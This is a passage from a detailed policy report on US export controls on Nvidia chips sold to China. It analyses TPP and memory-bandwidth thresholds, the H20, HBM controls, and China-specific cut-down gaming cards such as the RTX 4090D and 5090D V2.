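|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Notification | Notification |
| A Vietnamese company in Vietnam | Nothing | Nothing (ACA) |
| A Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | Nothing | Notification |
| A British company in Britain | Nothing | Nothing |
| A ByteDance subsidiary in Britain | Nothing | Notification |

The change closed an obvious gap in the rules, but it did not stop a local company in Vietnam from buying the cards and reselling them to China. US rules still apply to the cards after export, so the resale would also require a notification, though BIS would learn of it only if the reseller complied.

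The rest of the framework has lasted. The November 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* still excludes data-centre products that meet 3A090.a from NAC. Both exceptions also appear in BIS's *15 CFR Part 740*, a contents list that must date from late 2025 or after because it includes a Syria exception created in September 2025. BIS has since added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 and, in January 2026, eased its review of some data-centre chips for China, but it has not changed the October 2023 thresholds. In late 2026, a gaming card must still have a TPP below 4,800 to be exempt.

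### Nvidia's filings and the Chinese market

In a filing with the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement, Nvidia said the rule would affect the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The company expected no meaningful near-term effect on its financial results because demand elsewhere was strong enough to take up the supply.

A week later Nvidia disclosed that the government had brought the start date forward. Officials had told the company on 23 October that the licence requirement applied immediately to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected. The earlier date did not apply to the RTX 4090, which meets the TPP threshold but is not a data-centre product. The L40 was not listed either, which is consistent with its TPP of 2,896.

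Exporters therefore had until 17 November to send RTX 4090s to China without notifying BIS, and Chinese buyers had a month to stock up. The card's official starting price at its launch in China had been 12,999 yuan. Within days of the announcement many shops had sold out or raised their prices, and hardware news sites reported listings above 20,000 yuan. Prices also rose in the United States, where by the end of the year many sellers were asking more than $2,000 for the card, above its list price of $1,599.

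Asking prices are weak evidence of what buyers paid, and they do not show who the buyers were. Some of the increase was probably speculation by dealers who expected a shortage. There were also signs of demand from AI users. Hardware sites reported in November that Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and refitting them with slimmer coolers so that several would fit side by side in a server, a modification that a gamer with one card does not need.

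The rule also gave Nvidia a reason to make a slower version. Cutting the card's throughput by just over 9 per cent would bring it below 4,800 and remove the need to notify BIS. In late December Nvidia released such a variant, the RTX 4090D. It could have relied on notifications and kept selling the original, so its decision suggests that it did not trust the procedure to produce approvals reliably, although the company never gave that as its reason.

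### The case against controlling a gaming card by TPP

BIS said it was worried about chips that could train the most advanced AI models. The RTX 4090 is poorly suited to that job. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of the A100's 80. To train even a model with 8 billion weights, a company would normally have to split the work over several cards, connected only by PCIe. The 2023 rule no longer takes this slow connection into account.

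CSET notes that the new criteria cover much more than the chips needed to train frontier models, including high-performing gaming chips. Before BIS wrote the rule, a commenter on the 2022 controls had made a more general version of this complaint, warning that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it stopped companies from selling consumer technology around the world.

BIS answered that such chips are less powerful but "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems. It gave no example or measurement. The argument is plausible in principle, because a buyer with enough money and engineers can partly make up for slow links between chips, as DeepSeek did with the H800. But the H800 had about eight times the interconnect bandwidth of the RTX 4090 and three times its TPP, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how a cluster of gaming cards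 would perform. BIS's case would have been stronger if it had cited running and adapting existing models, which a single RTX 4090 does well, but it said the rule aimed to control training.

BIS also defended the rule on the grounds that it did not ban the card. In its press release, BIS said the notification requirement applied to "a small number of high-end gaming chips" and was meant to make shipments more visible and prevent misuse. The RTX 4090 needs only a notification, while the L40S, which uses the same chip design and has a TPP only 11 per cent higher, needs a full licence. Anyone who thinks gaming cards are useful in data centres would see this difference as a flaw, since a buyer can install an RTX 4090 in a server however Nvidia markets it.

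BIS acknowledged that the parameters might need refining and asked the public how to make them "more granularly cover only ICs that would raise concerns" for training large AI systems. It also asked how to define more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centres, and invited proposals for exempting chips whose hardware prevents their use in very large clusters. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with one another but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Chips in the group would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. Companies could then train small and medium-sized models on the product but could not combine many of these products to train a very large model.

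This proposal would have made interconnect speed grounds for an exemption again. The RTX 4090 would not have qualified without changes, because its PCIe connection is far faster than 1 gigabyte per second and its owner can link it to other cards over a network. Nvidia would have had to add a lock that a determined buyer could not remove, and gamers would have paid for circuitry they did not need.

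Another concern was that a fixed threshold would catch more gaming cards each year as they got faster. BIS wrote that Note 2 was meant to keep the controls from spreading to more non-data-centre chips over time, but the note also has a fixed ceiling. The RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card in 2020, had a TPP of about 2,270, and its successor, the RTX 4090, more than doubled that two years later. Below the top model, TPP has since grown more slowly. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia released in January 2025 as the second-fastest card of its next generation, has a TPP of about 3,600, which is 15 per cent more than the RTX 4080 and still a quarter below the threshold.

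## The H20 and the case for controlling memory bandwidth

The October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. On 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements for the Chinese market and would start mass production within a month. The most powerful was the H20, a data-centre chip. Nvidia cut its arithmetic throughput to 15 per cent of the H100's, which put it below the rule's limits, but gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100, because the rule did not limit bandwidth.

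### How the H20 fitted under the 2023 rule

The H20 performs 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to specifications quoted by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368. Before launch, the hardware site Wccftech gave the H20's performance density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The 2.9 figure matches a TPP of 2,368 divided by 814 square millimetres, the area of the die both chips use.

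The Bureau of Industry and Security required neither a licence nor a notification for a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if its performance density was below 3.2. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below the TPP limit and 9 per cent below the density limit. If it could perform another 4 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, its TPP would have reached 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and Nvidia would have had to notify the government of each order.

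The density limit also explains why such a slow chip has such a large die. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 square millimetres of logic silicon to stay below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia met this condition by using the H100's die with most of its tensor-core throughput disabled. Each H20 therefore uses as much of TSMC's advanced manufacturing capacity as an H100.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
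| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |

Because the 2023 rule had dropped the interconnect condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 full-speed NVLink. The H20 lacked most of the H800's arithmetic performance, but it gave Chinese buyers links between chips that were more than twice as fast.

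### Generating text on the H20 and the H100

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, which just fits on either chip. For a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second and the H100 to 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48. The H20's limit is 19 per cent higher, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage over the H100 in running language models at more than 20 per cent, and the Institute for Progress and others repeated the figure. It is so close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths that it probably describes generating text for one user or a few. The H100 is faster at other parts of the job, such as processing the prompt. With this model, a 2,000-token prompt requires about 280 trillion operations, which take at least 0.95 seconds on the H20 and at least 0.14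 seconds on the H100. The H20 then generates each token slightly faster, so it finishes first if the answer is longer than about 240 tokens.

The comparison is less simple when an operator batches many users' requests. Batching saves bandwidth because the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch, but it must still read each conversation's stored data separately for every new token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, that data takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a 1,000-token conversation takes up about 0.33 gigabytes and a 10,000-token conversation about 3.3 gigabytes.

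The table gives theoretical ceilings for this model. The last two rows assume a server with eight chips and as many conversations as its memory can hold.

| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user (tokens per second) | 57 | 48 |
| One chip, 2,000-token prompt (seconds) | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Eight chips, conversations of 1,000 tokens (tokens per second, all users) | 17,000 | 73,000 |
| Eight chips, conversations of 10,000 tokens (tokens per second, all users) | 8,900 | 7,300 |

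The H100 server is more than four times as fast with short conversations, because the H20 server is limited by its computing speed. With long conversations, both servers spend most of their time reading stored conversations from memory, and the H20 leads again. Actual speeds would be lower on both. Which chip is better at inference therefore depends a good deal on how long each user's conversation is.

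### The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) first regulated memory bandwidth by restricting a component. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that is "important for advanced computing". ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* places them in a new paragraph of the control list, 3A090.c. The threshold is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package.

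Bandwidth per unit area clearly separates HBM from the memory on gaming cards. Each of the H100's five HBM stacks moves 670 gigabytes per second and covers just over 100 square millimetres, which gives around 6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each of the RTX 4090's twelve memory chips moves 84 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, which gives 0.5. Together, the twelve chips give the card about 1,000 gigabytes per second, but a limit per square millimetre does not restrict that total.

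The control was aimed at companies that make their own AI processors, above all Huawei, which had been buying HBM abroad. It did not apply to processors already packaged with HBM, so a Chinese company could no longer buy the memory stacks alone but could still buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

The HBM stacks in an H20 are permanently attached, so a buyer cannot move them to a Huawei chip. This matters little to a buyer who wants to run models, since the H20 can run them itself. By April 2025 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which together would have held as much HBM as roughly a million of Huawei's leading chip, the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes.

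The control seems to have worked better at restricting Huawei, though only after a delay. News of it leaked almost six months before it took effect, and the Institute for Progress writes that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, still finds that HBM is Huawei's main constraint in 2026. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei this year, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

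### The argument that inference had changed the relevant metric

In *The H20 Problem*, published on 15 April 2025, the Institute for Progress argued that BIS had designed its thresholds for a kind of AI development that was already out of date. When BIS wrote them, a company built a leading model mostly by training it on existing text, a process limited by how fast chips can do arithmetic. Inference came afterwards, when customers used the product, but by 2025 developers were also using inference to improve the models.

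The think tank described several ways this happens. Developers use models to write synthetic text for training other models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the computing therefore goes into generating the attempts. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and their answers tend to improve with more steps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in early 2024 that inference accounted for 40 per cent of the use of the company's chips, up from 10 per cent six or seven years earlier.

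Of these uses, reasoning best supports the case for a bandwidth metric. Long chains of steps make conversations longer, and in long conversations the H20 can match or beat the H100 even on a fully loaded server. The case is less clear for synthetic text and reinforcement learning. No user is waiting for the output, so a developer can run very large batches, and the H100 is several times faster at these if the texts are short. However, reinforcement learning for reasoning models generates the long outputs that suit the H20.

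Members of both parties in Congress had been asking for limits on the H20 since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to Chinese AI. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the day the think tank published its paper. She argued that demand for chips like the H20 had risen because the new models perform better when they have more computing power as they run. She wrote that the previous administration "did not finish the job" because it restricted HBM but not the chips that contain it.

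John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in July that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could get at home in large numbers. Most people, he said, were comparing it with the better chips Americans could buy. He wanted the Commerce Department to replace fixed limits with a floating benchmark, set slightly above the current capability of Chinese chips.

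A floating benchmark would still need a metric. According to published estimates, Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, five times as many as the H20, but has less memory bandwidth, at 3,200 gigabytes per second. The H20 was therefore already far behind a Chinese chip in TPP when Moolenaar wrote, and his benchmark would have allowed its sale if it used that metric. The benchmark would have blocked the H20 only if it was based on memory bandwidth or supply. Moolenaar had a strong argument on supply. He cited an estimate by BIS head Jeffrey Kessler that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, less than a sixth of the number of H20s on order.

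The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to change the rules. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that it already restricted as a component, which would reuse existing definitions. Alternatively, it could add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust later. Only the second option could cover a card with ordinary graphics memory, however fast that memory was.

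### The supercomputer rule as a legal route

New thresholds take time to write, so the Institute for Progress also suggested using existing rules to stop the H20. The restriction on supplying Chinese supercomputers covers even fairly ordinary chips if the exporter knows the buyer will use them in one. The H20 is weak at 64-bit arithmetic, but the restriction also applies to systems that reach 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

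The think tank put the limit at about 2,700 chips per cluster, using the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format for AI. Moolenaar's letter cites the same paper but gives a limit of roughly 4,550, which follows from the H20's speed of 44 trillion operations per second in full 32-bit arithmetic. To stay within the lower limit, the buyers would have had to divide their order of 1.3 million chips among almost 500 clusters.

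The evidence that a buyer had already exceeded the limit was weaker. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, and the Institute for Progress calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. It concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. But the instructions in that code cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job that follows the main training run, so Tencent may have used other chips for the main run.

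### The letters of April 2025

The government had already done in private what Warren and the Institute for Progress were asking for. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies based in those countries. According to reports that day, the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner with President Trump. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and the company informed its investors the next day.

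Nvidia said in its filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that new licensing requirements applied to the H20, AMD's MI308, "and their equivalents" (*Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*).

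BIS appears to have imposed the requirement through is-informed letters to the two companies. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that BIS chose letters to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy. The leak of the HBM control shows why speed mattered. But a company without a letter has no text to consult, and a chip designer would need to know whether "equivalent" means equal to the H20 in memory bandwidth, in interconnect speed or in some sum of the two.

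The letters were expensive for the companies. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, and AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million. Nvidia (2025) eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter before the requirement took effect. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, so the letters probably stopped most of those chips from being delivered.

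### The limits passed on to Intel's customers

The only specific numbers to become public came from a third manufacturer. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report on what Intel had told its Chinese clients. They would need a licence for a chip that reached any of these limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth, meaning the bandwidth to the chip's memory
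- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two added together

The combined limit stops a manufacturer from building a chip just below both of the others, which could otherwise reach almost 2,500. Applied to the products discussed so far, and counting NVLink and PCIe as input and output, the limits give the following results:

| Product | Memory (GB/s) | Input and output (GB/s) | Sum (GB/s) | Limits reached |
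|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Memory, sum |
| A100 | 1,555 | 664 | 2,219 | Memory, sum |
| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 | None |
| L40 | 864 | 64 | 928 | None |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 | 64 | 1,072 | None |

According to the Financial Times, the H20 far exceeds the requirements. This is true of its memory bandwidth, which is almost three times the limit, and of its combined memory and input/output bandwidth. Its input/output bandwidth is slightly below the limit, so a restriction on that alone would not have covered the chip.

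The numbers are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's filing. Read literally, "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth" means 4,000 gigabytes per second or more, but Intel's clients were told the limit was 1,400. BIS may have sent the companies different letters, or Nvidia may have loosely summarised a stricter one. The second seems more likely, because Nvidia later reduced the bandwidth of a gaming card for China to just under 1,400. But BIS has not published the limits, and the only public evidence for them is one newspaper's account and how manufacturers have behaved since.

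A limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second severely restricts text generation. A chip just below it could produce at most 20 tokens per second for one user of the 70-billion-weight model, about a third of the H20's ceiling. Splitting the model over several such chips would combine their bandwidth, but the buyer would need more chips, and the combined limit would leave only about 300 gigabytes per second for the links between them.

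### The case for selling the H20

Huang objected that the controls would not achieve their aim, though he did not dispute that the H20 was useful. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, he argued that they encourage the growth of Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. He still held that view in April 2026, when he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

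A related argument is that if Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will fix the faults in Huawei's software and build tools for it, making those chips more attractive in other countries too. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform take work to move to another company's hardware, which gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Lutnick argued on television in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers hooked on American technology, while holding back the best ones. Six months earlier, he had told senators that China must not use American tools to compete with the United States.

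Mike Kappes, a chip executive, told S&P Global (2025) that once China has its own chip capability, American suppliers are "out of the picture". Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, warns that demand could fall if developers run open-source models on competitors' platforms.

Both sides agree that China wants to replace American chips, but they disagree about how soon it can and whether American sales would slow it down. In the short run, the production estimates support the critics of H20 sales, because Huawei could not have filled an order for 1.3 million chips in 2025 however much money it received. The software argument is stronger over a longer period, but it assumes that the Chinese government would let its companies remain dependent on American technology, and Beijing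 soon showed that it would not.

The Institute for Progress argued that each H20 took the place of a better chip for an American or allied buyer, because Nvidia could sell every advanced chip that TSMC made for it. This was a sound point about new production, since the H20 and H100 use the same die. It did not apply to the finished H20s in Nvidia's warehouses, which nobody could turn into H100s.

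### The reversal and the state of sales

In July 2025, three months after the letters, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Some analysts saw this as part of a trade in which China resumed exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Tahra Hoops of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told S&P Global that the United States was "being forced to trade away export controls" because it had no domestic supply of such materials.

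The government kept the licence requirement but began to approve applications, and said it expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of August that a few Chinese customers had received licences, but that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July. By its annual report in early 2026, Nvidia had sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under the licences. That is about 5,000 chips at the average price of roughly $12,000 that the Institute for Progress uses.

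Supply was part of the reason, because Nvidia had given up its manufacturing slots at TSMC in April and could not restart production quickly. The Chinese government was probably the bigger obstacle. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in late July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials urged companies not to buy it.

In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review to the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so buyers who could get one had little reason to want an H20. The rule was also the first to publish a ceiling on memory bandwidth.

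Nvidia no longer ships the H20 or the H200 to China. In November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes both chips, to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of them were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. A company spokesperson said the shipments had stopped despite existing US approvals, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

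The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of their chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that it covers chips in 3A090 and the related entries. The H20 is not in 3A090, because Nvidia designed it to stay out. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company without coming under the rule, although H20s generate text about as fast as the H100s it covers.

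## Nvidia's cut-down gaming cards for China: RTX 4090D, 5090D and 5090D V2

Around the time it designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, Nvidia also began making slower versions of its top gaming card to sell in China. The RTX 4090D, from December 2023, has fewer cores than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090D, from January 2025, has as many cores as the RTX 5090 but lower AI throughput. The RTX 5090D V2, from August 2025, also has less memory and less memory bandwidth. All three are just below the limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP). The V2 also seems to fit under a memory bandwidth limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never published.

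The table gives Nvidia's advertised AI throughput in trillions of operations per second. The figures for the 5090 family are from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, and the TPP figures follow from the advertised throughput.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16,384 | 14,592 | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
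| Power (watts) | 450 | 425 | 575 | 575 | 575 |
| Advertised AI throughput | 1,321 | 1,177 | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 4,708 | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |

### RTX 4090D: fewer cores

The RTX 4090D went on sale at 12,999 yuan, the same price as the RTX 4090 at its launch in China. The D stands for dragon, the Chinese zodiac animal for 2024. Nvidia used the same chip design and memory as in the RTX 4090 but enabled 114 processor blocks instead of 128. Each block has its own tensor cores, so having 11 per cent fewer blocks reduced AI throughput by the same proportion.

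Nvidia advertises 1,177 trillion sparse operations per second at 8 bits for the RTX 4090D, which gives a TPP of 4,708, or 1.9 per cent below the limit. Nvidia cut the card down slightly more than it had to, since a version with 116 blocks would have had a TPP of about 4,790.

Nvidia said the RTX 4090D was about 5 per cent slower than the RTX 4090 in games at 4K resolution. The Chinese hardware site EXPreview measured a similar loss in games and about 10 per cent in AI tests. Games lose less because their speed also depends on memory and the computer's main processor, neither of which Nvidia had slowed. An AI job that keeps the tensor cores busy loses nearly the full 11 per cent.

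A bulk buyer could make up for the RTX 4090D's lower TPP by ordering slightly more cards, since ten RTX 4090Ds have about the same combined TPP as nine RTX 4090s.

A few weeks before the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and it could still do AI work, she would control it the next day. Nvidia said it had consulted the government extensively about the RTX 4090D, and BIS did not restrict the card. A lower TPP threshold, such as 4,500, would probably have achieved little, because Nvidia could have switched off a few more blocks and sold a card just under that limit.

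### RTX 5090D: the same cores, less AI throughput

The same method would have been much more costly for the next generation. Nvidia advertises the AI throughput of the RTX 5090 in a 4-bit floating-point format that the RTX 4090's tensor cores do not support, and again gives the sparse figure. To get the TPP, that figure has to be halved and then multiplied by 4:

- RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704
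- RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The RTX 5090's TPP is only 27 per cent higher than the RTX 4090's, although the advertised figures make it look two and a half times as fast. That still puts it 40 per cent above the limit of 4,800. To get below the limit by removing cores, Nvidia would have had to switch off at least 49 of the card's 170 processor blocks, which would have noticeably reduced its gaming performance.

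With the RTX 5090D, Nvidia instead kept all the cores, the clock speeds and the memory, and reduced only the AI throughput, by 29 per cent. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported a resulting TPP of 4,750, which is 1 per cent below the limit. The card went on sale on 30 January 2025 for 16,499 yuan, or about $2,250. Without China's 13 per cent value-added tax, that is roughly $2,000, the American list price of the RTX 5090. As with the RTX 4090D, Chinese buyers got no discount for the lower performance.

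Games should run about equally fast on the RTX 5090 and 5090D, because the graphics hardware is the same. A possible exception is games that use Nvidia's DLSS software, which uses the tensor cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames. 3DTested did not expect a large effect, since the RTX 5090D has about 31 per cent more AI throughput than the RTX 5080, which supports the same DLSS features.

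Reports differed on how much AI performance the 5090D lost. Before the launch, HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* suggested that the restrictions could leave the card of interest only to gamers. Tom's Hardware later called the difference between the RTX 5090 and the 5090D marginal. Both can be right, because the loss depends on the task. Image generation, fine-tuning and the processing of long prompts depend mostly on arithmetic, so they could lose up to 29 per cent of their speed. Text generation for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia did not reduce.

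### How Nvidia enforces the throughput limit

Nvidia has not explained in detail how it limits the RTX 5090D's performance. The card has the same number of cores and the same clock speed as the RTX 5090, so Nvidia must limit it by some means other than removing cores. HotHardware reported a forum user's pre-launch claim that the driver, and presumably the card's firmware, reduces performance when it detects certain workloads, including AI. The claim has only weak support.

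This kind of limit might be easier to remove than one that depends on disabled hardware. 3DTested compared it to the limiter that Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021 to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia accidentally released a driver that switched that limiter off on one model, and by 2022 mining software could bypass it on the others.

The 2022 interconnect condition covered any speed that a buyer could restore by reprogramming the chip, whereas TPP depends on the manufacturer's published figures. An exporter can check an RTX 5090D against the limit from its datasheet, but the datasheet doesn't show how hard it would be to restore the missing 29 per cent.

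### The end of RTX 5090D deliveries

The RTX 5090D was on sale for only a few months before supply stopped. In spring 2025, soon after the government's letters about the H20, Nvidia reportedly told card makers to stop selling it. According to TweakTown's *AIB partners told by NVIDIA to stop selling GeForce RTX 5090D*, Colorful and Palit had stopped selling it, and a maker of cooling parts for the card had received notice to end its preparations.

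The published rules do not explain this, because Nvidia sold the RTX 5090D for gaming and its TPP was below 4,800, which exempted it from 3A090. Asia Times wrote in May 2026 that Washington had blocked the card, but neither BIS nor Nvidia has published such an order. The restriction may have been in the private letter Nvidia received, or Nvidia may have stopped selling the card as a precaution because it was unsure what the letter covered.

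Within weeks, specifications leaked for a replacement called the RTX 5090DD. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China* linked the card's lower memory bandwidth to the H20 restrictions.

In July the government promised Nvidia licences for the H20, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 5090D V2 might not happen for China* questioned whether the new card was still needed. Nvidia launched it anyway in August, as the RTX 5090D V2. The promise had not removed the licence requirement, so Nvidia still had a reason to sell a card that needed no licence.

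Reports conflict on the V2's price. Tom's Hardware reports the same list price as the RTX 5090D's, while Pabia (2025), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price*, gives 14,999 yuan, with card makers' own models at 16,999 yuan or more.

### Did Nvidia design the V2 for a limit of 1,400 GB/s?

The limits reported for Intel's Chinese customers were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth and 1,700 for memory and input/output bandwidth combined. The V2's memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second is 4 per cent below the first limit. The closeness could be a coincidence, so the other designs Nvidia could have chosen are worth checking.

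Each memory chip on the RTX 5090 holds 2 gigabytes and has a 32-bit connection to the processor. Each bit of that connection carries 28 gigabits per second, so each chip adds 112 gigabytes per second of bandwidth (32 × 28 ÷ 8). The RTX 5090 and 5090D have sixteen of these chips. On the 5090D V2, Nvidia disabled four memory channels and left four places on the circuit board empty. Nvidia could in principle have used the RTX 5080's faster memory chips on the V2, which carry 30 gigabits per second on each bit of the connection.

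The table compares these options with the reported limits. The sum includes 128 gigabytes per second for the PCIe connection.

| Design | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth plus PCIe (GB/s) | Reported limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (RTX 5090D) | 32 | 1,792 | 1,920 | Both |
| 14 chips | 28 | 1,568 | 1,696 | 1,400 |
| 13 chips | 26 | 1,456 | 1,584 | 1,400 |
| 12 faster chips | 24 | 1,440 | 1,568 | 1,400 |
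| 12 chips (V2) | 24 | 1,344 | 1,472 | None |

At the memory speed Nvidia used, twelve is the largest number of memory chips that stays within both limits. Under the combined limit alone, Nvidia could have kept fourteen chips and 28 gigabytes. The V2's memory is therefore what would result from removing chips from an RTX 5090D until it met both limits. Nvidia also left the TPP at 4,750, which suggests that only the memory system was a problem.

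Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was also preparing a data-centre card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with the same type of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. Since both cards come in just below 1,400, Nvidia was probably aiming for that number.

Nvidia may have had other reasons for the V2's design. Twelve chips give a 384-bit memory connection and 24 gigabytes, which is conventional for a top gaming card and matches the RTX 3090 and 4090. Using fewer chips also costs less and would let Nvidia use processors with faults in some of their memory channels. Nvidia could have met the reported limits without cutting capacity by keeping all sixteen chips and running them about 22 per cent slower, although owners often speed up their cards' memory and could have undone much of that reduction.

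These reasons explain why 24 gigabytes was convenient, but not why Nvidia redesigned a card it had launched seven months earlier. A bandwidth limit probably prompted the redesign, but this is an inference. Nvidia published the V2's specifications without naming such a limit, and BIS has not confirmed that the limits reported for Intel's customers applied to Nvidia or to gaming cards. In its April 2025 filing, Nvidia mentioned only chips that matched the H20's bandwidth, and the RTX 5090D has less than half of that.

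### What the V2 lost in games

3DTested's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks* reproduced tests by the Chinese site Yesky in which the memory cut had little effect on game performance. The figures are frames per second.

| Game and resolution | RTX 5090D | V2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077, 1440p | 424 | 418 | 1.4% |
| Cyberpunk 2077, 4K | 290 | 289 | 0.3% |
| Hogwarts Legacy, 1440p | 300 | 297 | 1.0% |
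| Hogwarts Legacy, 4K | 259 | 253 | 2.3% |
| Borderlands 3, 1440p | 258 | 256 | 0.8% |
| Borderlands 3, 4K | 164 | 161 | 1.8% |
| Far Cry New Dawn, 1440p | 244 | 243 | 0.4% |
| Far Cry New Dawn, 4K | 197 | 195 | 1.0% |

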